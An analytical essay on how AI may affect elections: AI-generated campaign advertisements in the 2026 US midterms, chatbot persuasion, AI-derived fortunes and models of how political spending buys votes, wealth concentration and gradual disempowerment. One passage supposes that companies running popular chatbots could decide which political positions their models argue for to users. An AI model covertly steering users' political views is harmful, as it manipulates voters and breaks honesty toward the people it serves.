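People in these experiments generally heard from one side's chatbot on each issue. In an election, the other side can use one too, and the two effects would partly cancel out, as the effects of opposing television advertisements do. The gain would last only while one side was ahead in using AI.

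Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republicans were adopting AI quickly while many Democrats were wary of it. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) had predicted such a gap and argued that it could give one side a systematic advantage. Republicans then lost across the country. They might have done worse without AI, but any advantage it gave them was too small to prevent these losses in a bad year.

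Much of what voters saw was AI-generated video. Deseret News (2026) describes an advertisement from Ken Paxton's primary campaign in Texas that showed his opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat. Cornyn replied with an AI-generated video of Paxton driving with his alleged mistresses. By early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had counted at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI and just under $80 million in spending on them.

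Campaigns and groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, according to a later count that Nieman Lab reported in November 2026, citing Poynter. That is about 1.5% of the more than $12 billion spent on political advertising, though both counts probably miss advertisements that nobody recognised as AI. The $187 million also went mostly to getting the advertisements seen. AI can replace the actors and the film crew, but a television station charges the same for the slot however the campaign made the video.

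It is not clear that these videos won votes. According to the polling site FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, evidence is growing that they can backfire on the candidate they are meant to help. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial from 2026 that measured how a campaign's AI advertisements or chatbots affected actual votes.

### Who already has voters' attention?

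The companies that run popular chatbots don't have to pay to reach people, because hundreds of millions already use these chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. An ordinary donor can't buy this kind of access with an advertising budget. In their study of debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a contest have equally good AI, power could shift to the companies that supply it. A company could, for example, decide which positions its models will argue for.

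Users might still resist if they noticed. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics and persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. A company that openly used its chatbot to help one party would probably lose some influence over the other party's voters, whom it would most need to persuade.

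## Would the limits hold for the fortunes that AI may create?

AI may affect politics more through the wealth it creates than through the messages it writes, because a rich enough donor can influence an election even if each extra vote is expensive to win. The federal and state elections of 2026 cost about $22 billion, if total costs rose in line with advertising. Several AI-related fortunes are already many times larger than that.

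The table compares that cost with 1% of the value of some of these fortunes and companies. The figures for Elon Musk, Larry Page, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang come from a Forbes ranking for December 1, 2026, published in InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, valued Anthropic and its founders' shares the day after the company went public. OpenAI's figure is the valuation it is seeking from new investors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

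| Person or company | Value | 1% of it | Share of the cost of the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $12.5 billion | 57% |
| Anthropic | $1.1 trillion | $11 billion | 50% |
| Elon Musk | $890 billion | $8.9 billion | 40% |
| Larry Page (Google) | $244 billion | $2.4 billion | 11% |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | $218 billion | $2.2 billion | 10% |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | $133 billion | $1.3 billion | 6% |
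| Each of Anthropic's seven founders | $20 billion | $200 million | 0.9% |

Much of this wealth comes from rockets, cars and advertising, but investors' hopes for AI have raised most of these share prices. Candidates and outside groups on both sides reported spending roughly $7 billion on the 2026 House and Senate races, which is less than one percent of Musk's fortune.

Elections in other countries can be far cheaper. If a party had run a candidate in all 650 British constituencies in 2017 and each had spent £13,000, the limit in a typical constituency, the total would have been about £8.5 million. In France, 577 candidates spending €53,000 each would spend about €31 million in total. One percent of one Anthropic founder's shares would pay for either several times over. These sums leave out national party campaigns, and spending caps would stop candidates from using the extra money.

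### What stops owners from spending this wealth?

According to Forbes' *8月全球十大富豪* (2026), Musk's fortune consists mainly of shares in SpaceX (38% of the company) and Tesla (11%). Selling a large block of shares quickly would push down the price. His fortune shrank by $363 billion in July 2026, more than anyone else in the world owned, but he still had $690 billion, about 31 times the cost of the 2026 elections. Falling share prices would be a serious obstacle to spending half of such a fortune on politics, but not to spending 1%.

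Founders may also refuse to sell because they would lose control of their company. Anthropic's founders don't have this problem because together they control 50.1% of the shareholder vote on most matters through a special share (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Each founder can give away 98% of their own stock and still help decide how that share votes, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

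The founders have also pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes. The pledge is voluntary and they can withdraw it. If they keep it, they will still have about $28 billion between them at November's share price, more than the 2026 elections cost. The money they give away could also affect politics, because US charities can pay for research that supports a policy, although they can't campaign for candidates.

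Charitable money can also stay unspent for a long time. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025% of its holdings.

Each Anthropic founder sold about $280 million of shares when the company went public. Together they received almost $2 billion, about as much as the 20 biggest donors put into the 2026 federal races. The founders may not want to spend it on politics, but they could match those donors without selling anything else.

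### How much would a hundred times more money buy?

The answer depends on how election results respond to money, and two simple illustrations give very different answers. In the contest model with r equal to 1, a side's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If both sides spend $1 billion, each has a 50% chance. If one side raises its spending to $10 billion, its chance rises to 10/11, or 91%, and at $100 billion it would be 99%.

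Suppose instead that each doubling of a candidate's spending adds half a percentage point to their share of the vote. Spending ten times as much is about 3.3 doublings, which would add about 1.7 points, and spending a hundred times as much would add about 3.3 points.

The next table converts expected vote shares into chances of winning. It assumes that results follow a bell curve around the expected share, with about two in three falling within four points of it.

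| Spending compared with the opponent's | Chance of winning, contest model | Chance with half a point per doubling, expected to get 50% | Chance with half a point per doubling, expected to get 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 11% |
| 10 times as much | 91% | 66% | 20% |
| 100 times as much | 99% | 80% | 34% |

In the contest model, only money matters. If each doubling of spending adds half a point, a candidate who starts well behind would probably still lose after outspending the opponent by a hundred to one.

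The doubling rule fits the evidence better for well-known candidates in general elections. Jacobson's formula for House challengers also gave a fixed gain per doubling of spending, about 2.5 points, but selection inflated that figure. Levitt's estimates from rematches were about a tenth of earlier ones, which would suggest roughly a quarter of a point per doubling. Half a point is a guess between the two.

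The contest model fits Bloomberg's presidential campaign poorly. With r equal to 1, the model gives him a 62% chance of beating Steyer, Sanders and Warren, based on his spending. One defeat can't disprove a 62% chance, but he got only 13% of the vote on Super Tuesday.

The doubling rule probably understates the effect of money on ballot measures. Opponents of California's billionaire tax outspent its supporters by 11 to one. Under the rule, that should have lowered support by 1.7 points, but support fell by about six. Newsom's opposition and other causes may explain some of the difference, but money also seems to have more effect when voters have no party label to guide them, as was the case here.

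Neither curve is reliable for extreme spending gaps, because researchers have not studied a large election in which one side outspent a serious opponent by a hundred to one.

### Would richer donors spend more?

In the contest model, how much rivals spend depends on the value of the prize, not their wealth. A company worth $1 trillion should spend as much to win a $100 million subsidy as a company worth $1 billion. Being richer changes a donor's spending only if they couldn't afford to spend enough before, or if government decisions are now worth more to them.

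Lack of money has rarely limited political giving. Ansolabehere and colleagues calculated that PACs spent about $300 million in the 2000 cycle on overheads and other activities that their parent companies and unions could have paid for directly. If the parent organizations had done so, the PACs could have almost doubled their contributions without raising more money.

But the stakes have grown. A federal rule that reduced Anthropic's value by 1% would cost its shareholders $11 billion. In Tullock's model, two equal rivals competing over $11 billion would each spend $2.75 billion if r were 1, which is about 35 times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races in 2026. Either r is far below 1, or these donors have so far spent much less than the stakes would justify.

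People with larger fortunes have more to lose from a wealth tax. A 5% tax like the one Californians rejected would cost someone with $890 billion about $44.5 billion, twice the cost of the 2026 elections.

Spending would also rise with wealth if rich people give mainly because they enjoy it, as Ansolabehere and colleagues believe most donors do. Musk gave about 0.05% of his fortune in the 2026 cycle. At the same rate, someone with $10 trillion would give $5 billion per cycle, nearly a quarter of all spending on the 2026 elections.

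### What if nobody can match the donor?

A huge fortune could matter most when the other side is poor. Suppose control of some policy is worth V to each side, but the poorer side has only B to spend. With r equal to 1, the richer side expects to gain

Vx / (x + B) − x

if it spends x. It should stop when another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when VB/(x + B)² = 1. Its best choice is therefore

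x = √(VB) − B

If the prize (V) is worth $80 billion and the poorer side's budget (B) is $1 billion, the richer side spends about $7.9 billion and wins 89% of the time. If neither side had a budget limit, each would spend $20 billion and win half the time, so the opponent's small budget lets the richer side spend less and win more often.

If money has little effect, however, the richer side's extra money gives it no advantage. At r = 0.04, the value that fitted the defence firms, neither side would want to spend more than $800 million, and the poorer side can afford that.

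So far, wealthy donors have usually faced opponents with enough money to respond. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) found that the 25 largest individual donors to outside groups favoured the Republican side by $849 million to $173 million, or nearly five to one. But other donors made up most of the difference, bringing total outside spending to $1.91 billion for the Republican side and $1.71 billion for the Democratic side.

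Small donors could not have closed a much larger gap. Talarico spent about $136 million by late October, according to USAFacts, more than any other congressional candidate in 2026. That was enough to compete with more than $200 million from Musk, but Talarico had no prospect of raising enough to compete with $2 billion. If one person gave $20 billion to a party's super PACs, 21 million small donors would have to give about $950 each to match it. The same number of small donors gave to campaigns in 2000, and their average contribution was $115.

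Other rich people might fund the opposing side instead. The AI boom has created many of them. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early Anthropic employees each held shares set to be worth $100 million or more. One percent of their combined wealth would be at least $400 million, close to what Musk gave in 2026. But Musk already has more than the next three people on the Forbes list combined, so he could outspend any other individual.

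Rich people also have some interests in common. Many AI investors disagree about AI regulation, which is why Alex Bores had a well-funded defender, but far fewer of them would pay to defend a tax on billionaires. A single fortune may therefore matter less than several fortunes whose owners want the same thing.

### Which other limits would a larger fortune weaken?

Super PACs have already made legal caps on contributions unimportant for the very rich, so larger fortunes can't weaken those caps further. Michael Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Cameron that the 2026 midterms showed the "collapse of campaign finance law".

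Caps on total spending should hold up much better, because they limit what a campaign can spend however rich its backers are. Their weak points are spending by supposedly independent groups and the penalties for breaking the rules. A trillionaire backer could easily pay a fine that would bankrupt most candidates, so the penalty has to be the loss of something money can't replace, such as the seat.

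Saturation gets worse as spending rises, because advertising slots before an election are limited and so is the time people will spend watching them. Advertisers spent $11.2 billion on the 2024 elections, according to AdImpact figures in Political Wire's *Midterms Could Become Most Expensive Campaign Ever* (2026), and more than $12 billion in 2026. A donor who added another $12 billion would mostly bid up the price of the same slots. Opponents who couldn't afford the higher prices might get fewer slots, although candidates' discounted rates give them some protection.

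A very rich person can avoid this problem by buying a newspaper or social network that people already use. Jeff Bezos bought The Washington Post for $250 million, less than a tenth of 1% of what he now owns, and Musk owns X. An owner can influence what people see every day, not just in advertisements before an election. But an owner who promotes their own views too heavily may be left with an audience that already agrees.

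More money won't make voters trust a candidate they dislike. The richest self-funders could already afford all the advertising they wanted, and most of them still lost. A donor can avoid this limit by backing somebody more popular. Donors can also fund attacks on an opponent, which can work even if voters know little about the candidate they are meant to help. Semblen found that outside groups in 2026 spent 68% of their money opposing candidates and the rest supporting them.

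Backlash might become stronger. The evidence for it in Musk's 2026 campaign is weak, but he provided only about 2% of the money spent on that year's elections. If one person supplied half of the money, every opponent would have the same easy target, and even voters who like that person's party might worry about who controlled it. But a donor's notoriety has a limit. Most voters may react no differently to $20 billion than to $2 billion, since both seem enormous.

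A larger fortune also makes it safer for politicians to rely on a donor's promises and more dangerous to ignore the donor's threats. A senator who breaks a promise to an ordinary donor loses one supporter. If the donor pays for half of the party's advertising, breaking the promise may also hurt the senator's colleagues, so they have a reason to enforce the deal. This is probably the biggest change that extreme wealth would bring to donors' dealings with politicians.

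But politicians can threaten rich people too. The government can tax their companies, break them up or cancel their contracts, and a person with more wealth has more to lose. An AI company that needs permits for data centres and government approval for its models could be as exposed to these threats as Musk's companies are. Its owners may give money to avoid punishment, in which case their donations would reflect the government's power rather than their own.

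### Could a donor buy many small races?

If each doubling of spending adds the same number of votes, a donor gains more by spreading money across many races. If one side of a major race has already received $100 million, another $900 million would increase its spending tenfold and add 1.7 points. The same $900 million could increase spending from $1 million to $10 million in 100 smaller races, adding 1.7 points in each. If all 100 were even beforehand, the donor's candidates would win about 66 instead of 50.

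In practice, the money could have more effect than this in some races, such as primaries and contests for minor offices, and much less in others. Most seats are safe for one party, so extra spending on general elections there would be wasted. The cheapest plan is probably to choose the nominees in safe seats, where few people vote in the primary and the winner is almost certain to take office.

Spending $500,000 on each of the roughly 7,400 state legislative seats in the United States would cost $3.7 billion, less than half of 1% of Musk's fortune. State legislatures pass their own AI laws, and in many states they draw congressional districts, so a donor who controlled enough legislatures would have influence beyond state politics.

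Such a plan would be hard to hide for long, because national reporters and party leaders would notice hundreds of expensive primaries, even if local newspapers might miss a single one. Rival donors could then concentrate their money on the races that decide who controls a chamber. Even a legislature full of people who owe their seats to one donor may not obey that donor, especially once they are well known enough to win without help.

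A donor could do the same in smaller countries, where a sum that hardly matters in a US Senate race could pay for a whole national campaign. Many countries ban foreign donations, so the donor would need local partners or a channel that the law doesn't cover.

### What could decades of spending achieve?

The effects of most campaign messages fade within weeks, but a donor can also pay for research institutes, training for young candidates, campaigns over judges, and constitutional changes like California's ban on new taxes on financial assets. These may affect policy long after the money is spent.

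A large fortune could pay for this kind of work indefinitely. If a donor put $10 billion into a fund that earned 4% a year after inflation, the fund could spend $400 million a year without shrinking. That is $800 million per two-year election cycle, well above Musk's total in 2026, and the $10 billion would be only a little over 1% of his fortune. If a ballot measure failed, the fund could pay for another attempt at every election until one passed in a favourable year.

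There is much less evidence about this strategy than about advertising. Randomised trials last months, and researchers can't observe how American history would have gone without a particular institute. Slow spending also gives opponents time to build their own institutions. And a donor who plans for 50 years has to trust future managers, who may not be born yet and may want different things from the founder.

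### Who thinks AI wealth will escape these limits?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, argues that AI could make wealth much more concentrated. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality keeps growing unless somebody stops it. Most economists thought he was wrong about the past. A common reason is that machines have needed workers, so building more machines made workers more valuable and raised wages. The paper considers whether Piketty could be right about the future. If robots can do all the work, owners can reinvest their profits in more robots, and wages no longer have to rise.

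They also discuss the "privatization of returns", in which more of the gains from investment go to people who own shares that the public can't buy. Private investors valued Anthropic, for example, at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. By the week the public could first buy its shares, in November 2026, it was worth about 18 times as much.

If Trammell and Patel are right, the richest people could keep pulling further ahead of anyone who might oppose them. When a fortune grows five percentage points a year faster than rival fortunes, its size relative to them doubles about every 14 years. Other donors could close a gap like the one in 2026, but they could not close one that kept doubling.

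Recent fortunes have been much less stable than this. Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle, lost about 40% of his wealth in a year, according to International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026). Huang fell out of the Forbes top ten after Nvidia's shares dropped by 25% in a month. If fortunes remain this unstable, no single family may stay at the top long enough to dominate politics. But the combined wealth of the ten richest people still rose from $2.6 trillion in August to $2.8 trillion in December.

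A stronger objection is that governments can stop the process by taxing capital. But the owners would have a strong incentive to prevent such a tax, and California's billionaires have just blocked a popular tax. Whether Trammell and Patel's forecast comes true may therefore depend partly on how well money can block popular taxes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" in a January 2026 essay that Sataua quotes. His company is one of the main sources of the new wealth, so he isn't neutral, but he was arguing against his financial interest.

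Others worry more about ordinary people's bargaining power than about the size of any fortune. Governments have had to look after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, governments have less reason to care what citizens want. People call the slow version of this process "gradual disempowerment". Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar idea the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which rulers who live off oil revenue can neglect their people.

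If a handful of AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, this would indirectly weaken the limits on political money. The government could lose a large part of its budget if one of them left, so politicians might give way to a threat to leave even if the company had never contributed to a campaign. Californians heard a milder version of this threat during the fight over the billionaire tax.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the argument that states could lose their incentive to put citizens first and that power could become concentrated as a result. But it expresses doubt that the leaders of governments and top AI companies would lose power themselves, unless the AI systems had goals of their own. On this view, the danger is that a few people gain control.

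The essay also questions whether AI would corrupt culture for long. People whom AI exploited would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who were flourishing. If so, even a donor who spent decades trying to change people's beliefs might have no lasting effect. The essay admits that this argument isn't conclusive, and people may be slow to see which habits are harming them.

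The comparison with oil also gives some reason for hope, because Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its voters kept control of the money. Citizens who no longer earn wages would still have votes and a strong shared interest in taxing whoever owned the machines. The limits may therefore hold better if countries set the rules for taxing and regulating AI wealth before its owners become too powerful to oppose.

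Elections protect people only against those who need to win them. The limits on buying political power never covered ways of gaining power that bypass voters, such as seizing it by force or controlling AI systems that a government can't function without.
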